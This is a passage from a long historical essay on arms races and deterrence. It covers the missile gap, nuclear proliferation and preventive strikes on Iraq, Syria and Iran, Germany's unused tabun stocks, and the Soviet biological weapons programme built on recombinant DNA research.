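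Some invented numbers show why protecting the weapons helps. Suppose that a state loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if its rival strikes first, and only 30 if it strikes first, because it destroys most of the rival's bombers on the ground. It should then attack whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will strike is above 30 per cent. In a bad crisis it might well do so, particularly if it suspects that its rival is making the same calculation. Now suppose that both sides put their missiles where a first strike cannot reach them. The state that strikes first then suffers retaliation and loses, say, 95. It should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming, so a false alarm is much less likely to start a war.

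The United States adopted this kind of protection in the early 1960s. It put Minuteman missiles in scattered concrete silos and sent Polaris submarines to sea with 16 missiles each. Neither measure gave either side a reason to stop building missiles. If each side has 200 missiles in silos, and it takes two missiles to destroy one silo, an attacker that fires everything still leaves the victim with 100. If the attacker builds 400, it can destroy every silo, so the other side builds more too. The balance can stay steady as long as both totals rise together. Submarines are less vulnerable to a larger enemy force, because extra missiles don't help the enemy find them.

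The Air Force also used Wohlstetter's argument for purposes that had little to do with stability. It could ask for more bombers if planners expected the enemy to destroy some on the ground. According to Kaplan, it accepted dispersal and airborne alerts but resisted hardened shelters, which might have weakened the case for the other two measures.

Khrushchev tried to deter the United States without paying for a missile force that could survive an attack, or even a large one. He may have gained some respect for a while. But a deterrent works only if the rival believes in it, and that belief gives the rival a reason to build more weapons. The United States expanded its arsenal, satellites then exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and the Soviet Union was left well behind.

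### Belfield's two sprints

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) compares the missile build-up with the Manhattan Project. Belfield argues that in both cases, able and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and helped their government to sprint, although the enemy had decided not to. Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a rapid ICBM build-up in 1958. The sprints mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, the bomb by perhaps a decade and large ICBM forces by about five years. Belfield wrote mainly for people who work on AI, and he advises them to check that a rival is really sprinting, to be wary of secrecy, and to remember that a government needs scientists' consent to sprint. He relies mainly on the account of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later said his secret clearances were his undoing because they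 gave him access to estimates that were wrong.

One reader objected that two cases do not show a pattern. Belfield had mentioned mistakes in the other direction, such as the American failure to expect a Soviet atomic bomb as early as 1949, but drew no lesson from them. He conceded that his essay was not adequate proof of a general tendency, and that a critic could accuse him of picking cases by their outcome. He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people ask whether they were in Ellsberg's position. This is a fair reply, but it means that a government cannot use the essay to estimate how likely it is to be mistaken.

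Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, because the Soviet Union did seem poised to dominate in rockets at the time of Sputnik. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible. He thought it more telling that the US continued its atomic bomb programme after learning in 1944 that Germany was far from a bomb, and its missile build-up after learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind.

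The missile gap is a weaker example than the German bomb of a race against a rival that wasn't racing. Germany had no serious bomb programme, whereas the Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States did, deployed hundreds of medium-range missiles and was developing two better ICBMs throughout the supposed gap. The Americans overestimated how fast the Soviets were building ICBMs, but they were much less wrong to expect a build-up, because the Soviets had only postponed theirs. Belfield also measures a sprint by its cost. He puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year, but gives no equivalent figure for the missiles.

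### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** A rival government, which was an outsider to the American missile programme. It presented Sputnik as science, but the rocket came from its own weapons programme.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** All of them, within days of the launch on 4 October 1957. The Soviet government alone knew how few missiles it had, and the American government found out in the summer of 1961.

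3. **What did it prove?** That a Soviet rocket could cross an ocean. It gave no instructions for building one and did not show that the Soviet Union had a missile force.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** The United States answered a belief about its rival, which rested on Sputnik, Khrushchev's boasts and guesswork. The interests of the Air Force and of the Democratic Party strengthened that belief, and the build-up continued after the evidence for it had gone.

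5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** It did not stop them from building missiles, and the wish for a secure deterrent was a reason to build them. It probably did discourage use. Even in 1961, when the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers, an American attack would have exposed Western Europe to hundreds of medium-range missiles.

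## Countries that could have built the bomb, and attacks on those that tried

After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. In the model from the first section, this means that *p* equals one for every state, and each state builds a bomb regardless of what its rival does. In fact, most states never tried. Many had no serious rival or no money, but Sweden, Japan, West Germany and South Korea had an enemy to worry about and good engineers, and they did not build the bomb either.

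### How many states tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper) and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine of those ten still have the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal.

The totals depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses a dataset based on Bleek's, counts a country as *considering* nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to get them, or improve its capabilities without a dedicated programme. A country *pursues* them if it has an active programme to acquire them or the ability to build them at short notice. It *possesses* them if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. Israel therefore counts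 as possessing them, although it has never announced a test. India's 1974 test did not by itself make it a nuclear power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

The rule about short notice matters for Iran. Our World in Data calls Iran the only country to have pursued the bomb recently, but American intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that it was not developing one. Both can be right if Iran wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly but had not decided to build one.

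On 21 March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that unless talks on a nuclear test ban treaty succeeded, there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were six in 1970, after China and Israel joined, and still six in 1975, or seven counting India.

Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and had reason to sound alarmed, but he was about right on how many governments would be interested in the bomb. According to Our World in Data, more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing it in the late 1970s. Together with the states that already had it, that comes close to his total. He overestimated how many would go through with it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller puts the actual pace at one new nuclear power every seven years on average (Miller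 (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*).

### Does one bomb produce the next?

*Reactive proliferation* means that a state seeks the bomb because another state has it or is getting it. People who expect this to happen repeatedly speak of nuclear dominoes. The order of events is not enough to show that they are right. The Soviet Union followed the United States, China followed both, India followed China and Pakistan followed India, as they would expect, but each state could also have had reasons of its own.

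China fits fairly well. Miller thinks its leaders started their programme largely because they believed the United States had used its nuclear arsenal to coerce them, first in Korea and then in the crises over Taiwan. The threats influenced them at least as much as the bomb's existence, which they had known about for a decade.

After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia began moving towards an arsenal, according to a passage from Miller's work in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014). Only India built one. Miller argued in an earlier article that this was in significant part because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

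The argument is hard to test because a country that builds the bomb counts as confirming it, while one that doesn't can be said to have been held back. American fears alone would not be enough to support it, since they existed in any case. One of the reviewers of Miller's book at ISSF, a forum on international security, accepted that officials were very worried about dominoes after China's test but doubted that 1964 was a sharp break, because some of them had been quite concerned before. What the four governments did before Washington pressured them is better evidence.

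Israel is the best counterexample to the idea that one country's bomb leads its rivals to build their own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Israel developed a nuclear capability in the late 1960s while surrounded by rivals, and that no regional arms race followed. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried to develop nuclear weapons later, but they moved slowly, and Iraq was also worried about Iran.

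India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974, ten years after China's first test. It had a motive before the Chinese test, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962. India made the plutonium for its device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It called the explosion peaceful, and did not build a usable arsenal until the late 1980s.

Pakistan began its bomb programme more than two years before India's nuclear test, so the test can't have started it. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came to power in December 1971, just after Pakistan lost a conventional war with India, and with it the eastern half of the country. In January 1972 he gathered Pakistan's scientists and asked them for a bomb. An essay from the Hoover Institution groups Pakistan with India and Israel as countries that wanted the bomb to offset their neighbours' advantage in conventional arms. India's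 test in 1974 made the work more urgent. That year Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working on uranium centrifuges in the Netherlands, offered Bhutto his help, and he later came home with the designs.

This does not quite refute the domino theory. In the model, a government acts on *q*, its estimate of what its rival will do, and that estimate can rise without a test. Bhutto had been saying since the 1960s that India would build a bomb. The date of a rival's test is therefore a poor guide to when a race began.

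France is a weaker case for reactive proliferation. Soon after Sputnik, France, West Germany and Italy discussed building nuclear weapons together because they doubted that the United States would fight for them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. But the French programme was several years old by then, and Miller thinks France's leaders mainly wanted to secure their country's standing as a great power.

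### Two countries that stopped

Sweden was a neutral country near the Soviet Union, with uranium and capable physicists. In 1947 it set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* describes the company's 1949 agreement with the defence research establishment. The company would build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium, so that the civilian programme could easily supply a bomb if parliament decided to build one.

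Parliament never did. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the armed forces realised that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft. Cole concludes in *Atomic Bombast* that politics, rather than a lack of technology, ended the programme. Jonter dates the end of more than twenty years of weapons research to 19 August 1968, when Sweden signed the *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Cole regards the final decision, in 1972, as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden kept the ability to build a bomb.

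South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme when it started to doubt the American security guarantee. President Nixon wanted Asian allies to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew a division of American troops from South Korea. When American officials discovered the programme, they threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, including loans for civilian reactors. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and in 1976 gave up its plan to buy a French plutonium plant. Taiwan sped up its own programme in the same period and also stopped under American pressure.

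West Germany had faced a similar choice in the 1960s. According to Miller, the United States made clear that West Germany could not have both the alliance and its own bomb, but also gave it a seat in a new NATO group that discussed nuclear strategy.

The model helps to explain why this combination worked. Without an ally, only an expected penalty above 80 deters a state that is certain its rival is building. Suppose an ally's protection reduces the state's loss without the bomb from 100 to 30. Building still costs 20, so it saves the state only 10, and any expected penalty above 10 will deter it. An ally can therefore deter the state with a much milder threat than an enemy would need, but the state must believe that the protection will last if it complies.

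### Guarantees, treaties and sanctions

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical comparison of many countries with a study of South Korea, and found that security guarantees make countries significantly less likely to seek the bomb. But the Hoover Institution essay argues that there is no significant relationship, because Britain and France built bombs although they had the firmest American guarantees available. Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards the bomb despite having guarantees.

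These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ladha also thinks that guarantees have generally worked well, and the three countries he lists as exceptions stopped before building a weapon. Britain and France decided to build the bomb before the NPT existed, when having one brought prestige. A country's confidence in a guarantee can also change under the same treaty, as South Korea's did between 1965 and 1971.

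The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. An essay on the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. Membership doesn't prove much either, since a government that doesn't want the bomb gives up little by signing. Miller thinks the treaty did change the reputation of new nuclear powers, which now risk being seen as outlaws, whereas France could hope to be seen as a great power. He also cites a study that found no significant association between the size of the American arsenal and other countries' pursuit of the bomb, which casts doubt on the common claim that the nuclear powers encourage proliferation by failing to disarm.

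After India's test, the United States made sanctions against proliferators automatic. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States, while sanctions actually imposed have usually failed. This is because governments that fear sanctions never start a weapons program or quickly stop, so sanctions fall on those that had already decided to accept them, such as Pakistan and North Korea. Looking only at the countries under sanctions would therefore make sanctions seem useless. Pakistan and North Korea are also poor, so the expense of a bomb is not enough to stop a determined government.

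Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argued that such programmes create political obstacles to a bomb. The first study counts agreements, while the second counts energy programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with a reactor, as Sweden's arrangements suggest, so the wish for a weapon may have led to the agreement.

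These findings rest on 16 or 17 programmes, so moving one country to another category can change a result. The cases are also not independent, because Washington applied lessons from one to the next. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, code each potential proliferator by the threat it faces, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it gets from allies. These are sensible measures, but each requires a judgement about what a government believed at the time.

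The guarantees may now be weakening. Five American former officials and scholars, writing in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), say South Korea, Japan, Poland and even Germany are becoming tempted to acquire nuclear weapons. They want a larger American arsenal, so they have an interest in making this claim. But Miller, who was more optimistic, also expected the danger to remain manageable only if the American government still wanted to reassure its allies.

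### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an almost finished research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors and French technicians worked at the site. The Israeli government expected Saddam Hussein to use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, while critics doubted that he could make much without the inspectors or the French noticing.

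Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor arguably succeeded, since Iraq never replaced the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But the attack may also have turned a vague ambition into a serious programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq had no well-organised weapons effort before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam to start one in secret. The secret programme enriched uranium instead of making plutonium, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands. Foreign governments did not learn its full extent until inspectors went in after the 1991 war.

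Both readings can be partly true, because Israel closed one route to a bomb and Saddam took another that nobody was watching. There is no agreed figure for how long the raid delayed a bomb, since that depends on how much plutonium the reactor would have produced. The second reading has much better evidence on whether the raid weakened Saddam's wish for a bomb. But he had been interested in one before 1981 and might have started a secret programme without the raid. A lost war and several years of intrusive inspection ended the programme.

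### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. Israel and the United States had concluded that it contained a nearly finished reactor, which North Korea had helped to build. American analysts were much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush decided against an American attack. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, said in 2011 that it very likely was one.

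Syria is not known to have tried again, so this is the clearest success among the three cases. Syria had one reactor and could not replace it without foreign help, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of oil money. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, which let the Syrian government ignore it. Civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can say whether the government stopped wanting a bomb or only lost the means to build one.

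### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran was further along than Iraq or Syria, and outsiders knew much more about it. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, though Iran insists its work has always been peaceful. A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily.

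Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. In twelve days they struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and several buildings at Isfahan, including one for converting uranium. The day before the war, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started and have never seen it. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear targets. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but the two sides had still not reached a settlement by mid-November.

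How long the strikes of 2025 delayed Iran's programme is disputed. President Trump said they had "obliterated" it. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at up to two years. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 the IAEA could not verify where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) adds that the agency cannot confirm whether Iran has stopped enriching and does not know how many centrifuges it has left. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the most enriched uranium was still near Isfahan.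 The bombing clearly did great damage to the known plants, but any precise estimate of the time Iran would now need for a bomb is a guess, because it depends on material and machines that nobody outside the country can count.

It is also uncertain whether the attacks hardened Iran's wish for a bomb. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) quotes a senior security official as saying that Iran would not send even a particle of enriched material abroad. Iran also turned down a Russian offer to take the uranium, saying it needed the material for nuclear-powered ships.

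One would expect that from a government that has decided to build a bomb, but also from one that is keeping its best bargaining chip and doesn't want to help its enemies choose targets. Sanctions are another possible cause, besides the bombing. The United Nations reimposed them in September 2025, and Iran then stopped carrying out a new agreement on inspections, though it did let inspectors into its power station at Bushehr a year later. The firmest conclusion is that the attacks left outsiders knowing much less about the programme, which makes it harder to tell what Iran has decided.

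In early 2024, Miller thought Iranian leaders might try to build a bomb, believing that Israel and the United States lacked the will or capacity to go to war over it. They can hardly believe that now, but that doesn't necessarily make them less likely to try.

### Destroying a programme and deterring one

An attack can destroy a programme's reactors and centrifuges without deterring anybody. Deterrence works by changing a government's decision, so once the attacker has struck, its threat against that target has failed. The attack may still deter other governments, but it is too early to tell in Iran's case, and it would be hard to prove because a government that drops a secret plan rarely says so.

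A threat of attack also has to come with a believable promise not to attack a state that complies. In the model, a 50 per cent chance of an attack with a penalty of 160 is just at the threshold for deterring a state. If the state thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being attacked even if it does not build, only the extra 10 points count against building, and the expected penalty for building falls from 80 to 16. Miller describes a growing pattern of countries being attacked after restraining their nuclear ambitions: Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Ukraine in 2022. The motives for those attacks varied, but a government deciding whether to comply will still notice the pattern.

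Attackers have also chosen targets with limited power to retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not come close to ruining Israel or the United States. North Korea could shell Seoul long before its first nuclear test in 2006, and nobody bombed its reactor. The Soviet army had similarly protected the Soviet programme in the 1940s. The record of preventive attacks therefore comes from the easier cases, and even among those, only the attack on Syria looks like a lasting success.

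### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** The United States, in 1945, was an outsider to every later programme. Civilian suppliers in Canada, France and the Netherlands were outsiders too, and some of their reactors and designs ended up in weapons programmes.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** All of them knew in August 1945 that a bomb was possible. They learned of China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 at once, but of secret programmes such as Iraq's only years later.

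3. **What did it prove?** Hiroshima had already proved feasibility, so later tests mainly showed who had the bomb. Instructions and materials spread separately, through civilian cooperation, theft and help from other states.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** Mostly a rival, but often its army or its expected bomb instead of one it had tested. Some answered an ally they no longer trusted, and France wanted status.

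5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** It stopped some from building it, for the first time in these cases. The threat of losing an ally or coming under sanctions worked on states that depended on the United States, usually together with protection. Threats of attack did not stop Iraq from trying again, and their effect on Iran is still unclear.

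## Nerve gas and genetic engineering: weapons drawn from civilian research

A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which foreign governments can sometimes trace. Chemical and biological weapons can be made mostly with what a pesticide factory or vaccine plant already has, and some of the discoveries behind them came from civilians with no military purpose. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve gas. His government kept it secret and made thousands of tons of it, but never used it in battle. In the early 1970s American biologists learned to move genes between organisms and published their methods. The Soviet Union secretly set out to make weapons with these methods, although the United States, its main rival, had just given up biological weapons.

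### How tabun reached the German army

Gerhard Schrader developed insecticides for the German chemical company I.G. Farben. In December 1936 he made a compound that killed insects in minute amounts, and soon afterwards a trace of it left him and his assistant short of breath and hardly able to see. The compound, later called tabun, was the first *nerve agent*, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles until the victim cannot breathe.

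A 1935 decree required German companies to report inventions of possible military value. According to War History Online, I.G. Farben told the army about tabun, and in 1937 Schrader demonstrated it to the army's chemical weapons experts. The army kept the patent secret and began to develop tabun as a weapon. Schrader and his colleagues later discovered sarin, which is even more poisonous.

A factory in Silesia produced tabun from 1942 until the Soviet army approached in early 1945. War History Online puts Germany's whole stock of poison gas at about 12,000 tons by the end of the war, but that is the usual figure for tabun alone. Germany never produced sarin on a large scale. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) cites an American army textbook that says German attacks with nerve agents would have been devastating and might have changed the outcome of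 the war. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know Germany had any.

### What Hitler heard in May 1943

On 15 May 1943 Hitler met his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and several industrialists and officers at his headquarters in East Prussia. One was Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben chemist who directed the government's committee on chemical weapons. After the war, Ambros described the meeting to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which was trying him for war crimes.

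Ambros reported that for most types of gas, Germany had less than half of what the general staff wanted. Hitler was disappointed and asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene, a product of the oil industry, could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros told him it probably did not, because tabun had been described in print since 1902 and both nerve agents appeared in patents. If Germany used them, he said, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

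The army had proposed to expand tabun production but withdrew the plan a few months later. In August 1944 the supporters of gas warfare tried again, and Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he and Speer had helped to stop them. He named the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann as supporters, though he admitted he had never spoken to any of them.

Ambros was wrong about the Allies, and he may have known it. HistoryNet reports that the chemist Frank Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. Dinan adds that Ambros sat on I.G. Farben's board and must have known that the patent was secret. He suspects that Speer, who opposed gas warfare, brought Ambros along to help talk Hitler out of it. This is possible, but it makes Ambros look better than he deserves, since his company used slave labour. His testimony has the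 same weakness, because a defendant had a motive to say that he had prevented a gas war.

Ambros may also have believed what he said. British chemists had been studying a weaker relative of tabun since early in the war, so it was reasonable to expect them to find the stronger ones. Some accounts add that he pointed to Allied journals, which had published nothing on this family of insecticides since 1939. Flerov had detected the American bomb project from a similar gap in publications, but this gap did not conceal a weapon. Frisch and Peierls had also assumed that an enemy could repeat their work, and they concluded that Britain should build a bomb. The same assumption gave Germany a reason not to use the nerve gas it already had.

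### Why Germany did not use tabun

Ambros's false claim cannot fully explain why Germany didn't use nerve gas, because Germany didn't use mustard gas against the Allies either, and everyone knew they had that too. The Allies held large stocks of mustard gas and phosgene from the previous war's arsenal, according to *World War II air campaign*, an amateur history page. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to drop gas on German cities if Hitler used it against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in June 1943. By then Allied bombers could reach those cities far more easily than German bombers could reach Britain. A toxicologist quoted by Hot Air thinks Hitler expected retaliation, even if not with the same gas.

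Practical objections to using gas mattered at some stages of the war. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* notes that German offensives relied on tanks and bombers followed closely by infantry, who would have had to march through contaminated ground. But the major offensives of 1940 and 1941 took place before the tabun factory was running. By 1944 Germany was mostly defending, and the Allied beaches in Normandy would have been an obvious target. The shortage of gas that Ambros reported was a better reason for caution, since an army that starts a gas war needs enough gas to continue it.

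Hitler's own attitude is the hardest to establish. Astro Awani's *Hitler gassed Jews during WWII but refused to use sarin against military* describes the popular theory that he held back because mustard gas had partly blinded him in 1918. There is little solid evidence for this, and his regime was murdering millions of people in gas chambers, so he had no general objection to poison gas. But Ambros had the impression in 1943 that Hitler did not want to use gas, while people around him did. Raymond Zilinskas, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, called the question "a real mystery".

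Fear of retaliation with ordinary gas is the best single explanation, because it accounts for why Germany used neither mustard gas nor tabun. Hitler thought tabun was the one gas in which Germany was ahead, which gave him a reason to make an exception for it, until Ambros led him to believe that the Allies had nerve agents too. This false belief probably strengthened the fear of retaliation, and so may have helped deter a nerve gas attack.

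Tabun did not start an arms race during the war, because only one side knew about it. British troops found German nerve gas shells in 1945, and the Soviet army captured the factory. Both sides of the Cold War then built up their own nerve gas stocks.

### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' pause

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have combined from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972, and the next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them. The technique had an obvious use in medicine, since bacteria might make human proteins such as insulin. But biologists also worried that somebody might accidentally create a dangerous microbe.

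In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, including several Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the risk of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned their recommendations into rules for its grants in 1976.

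Berg had an easier task than Szilard had in 1939. He was asking people to postpone experiments rather than hide results they already had, and nobody was preparing for a European war. The pause was also short, and few laboratories could do the work. But the organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and a voluntary pause among scientists who publish could not restrain the institutes that the Soviet government had by then been building in secret for several years.

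### Ovchinnikov's proposal

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the programme was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Soviet biology was also decades behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains how the programme nevertheless became the largest in the world. The official documents are still secret, so he relies mainly on former employees, who did not have the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions.

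Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with many contacts in the West, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He wanted to bring modern genetics to the Soviet Union and apparently thought the military was the quickest source of money. He is said to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure Ovchinnikov said it, but several scientists told him and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov was interested in weapons only as a way to get influence and funding.

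In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the party leadership a memorandum calling for the use of the new biology in weapons. The source is Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme who had heard about the memorandum from friends but had not read it. He said it was modelled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. That date is too early, and Flerov's letter of 1942 fits better.

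Ovchinnikov's ally in the defence ministry was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Zilinskas places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971. The General Staff, which planned Soviet forces, made most such decisions because the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took little interest in military details. A secret decree of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and founded Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug manufacturer but reported to the defence ministry.

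The decision therefore came before the discovery it was meant to exploit, recombinant DNA, which did not exist until 1972. But specialists could see it coming. Aleksandr Baev, one of Ovchinnikov's colleagues, recalled being alerted by an American paper in *Nature* on 22 November 1969 and by news that Congress was putting 10 million dollars into genetics. The Soviet programme then took its methods from published research. In 1974, the year of Berg's letter, a public Soviet decree ordered faster development of biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

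Ovchinnikov could persuade the leadership by arguing that the American military was likely to apply genetic engineering to weapons and that the Soviet Union was already far behind. Soviet officers were inclined to believe this because they had spent years copying American technology. They also took American publications as statements of official policy. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college printed a speculative article about weapons that would affect some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union an article like that would have had official approval, so Soviet readers assumed that the American one did too.

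This had happened before. After the Second World War the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said these publications were the main reason the Soviet government decided to strengthen its programme in the 1950s.

### The American renunciation and Soviet disbelief

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, partly because the weapons were not militarily useful and a country with a large nuclear arsenal could do without them even if its rival kept them. Between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection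 system.

Soviet fears persisted despite the renunciation. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The usual story was that the work had moved to universities and private companies. This was almost impossible to disprove, since ordinary medical research uses much of the same equipment and Biopreparat had itself shown that a nominally civilian organisation could hide weapons work.

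Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the generals get money, and here the exaggeration also suited Ovchinnikov and Smirnov. If he is right, some of the people who argued for the programme did not believe in the threat they described.

American intelligence may have made matters worse by deceiving the Soviets, a possibility Garthoff (2000) raised in *Polyakov's Run*. The United States had publicly renounced biological weapons, but it used double agents to tell Moscow that it still had a hidden programme. One of them was Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence who was secretly working for the Americans. In January 1973, around the time this information was arriving, the Soviet leadership intensified its own biological weapons work.

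If Zilinskas's dates are right, the deception cannot have started the new Soviet programme, because the decision to start it had been made by 1971. It could have helped Smirnov win later arguments over money or convinced the intelligence chiefs, though Zilinskas thinks they knew better. The 1973 coincidence is suggestive, but Soviet officials had made similar claims without any help from the deception. A secret decree of August 1967 had already ordered the Soviet Union to match American chemical and biological preparations.

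### The programme's size and exposure

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind any country has undertaken. Estimates of its peak staff run to about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. The programme included military laboratories, five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and parts of the health and agriculture ministries. Zilinskas lists nine agents that it had turned into weapons before genetic engineering and 15 in the later period, including four against livestock. Scientists also tried to engineer germs that were harder to treat or better suited to military use than natural strains.

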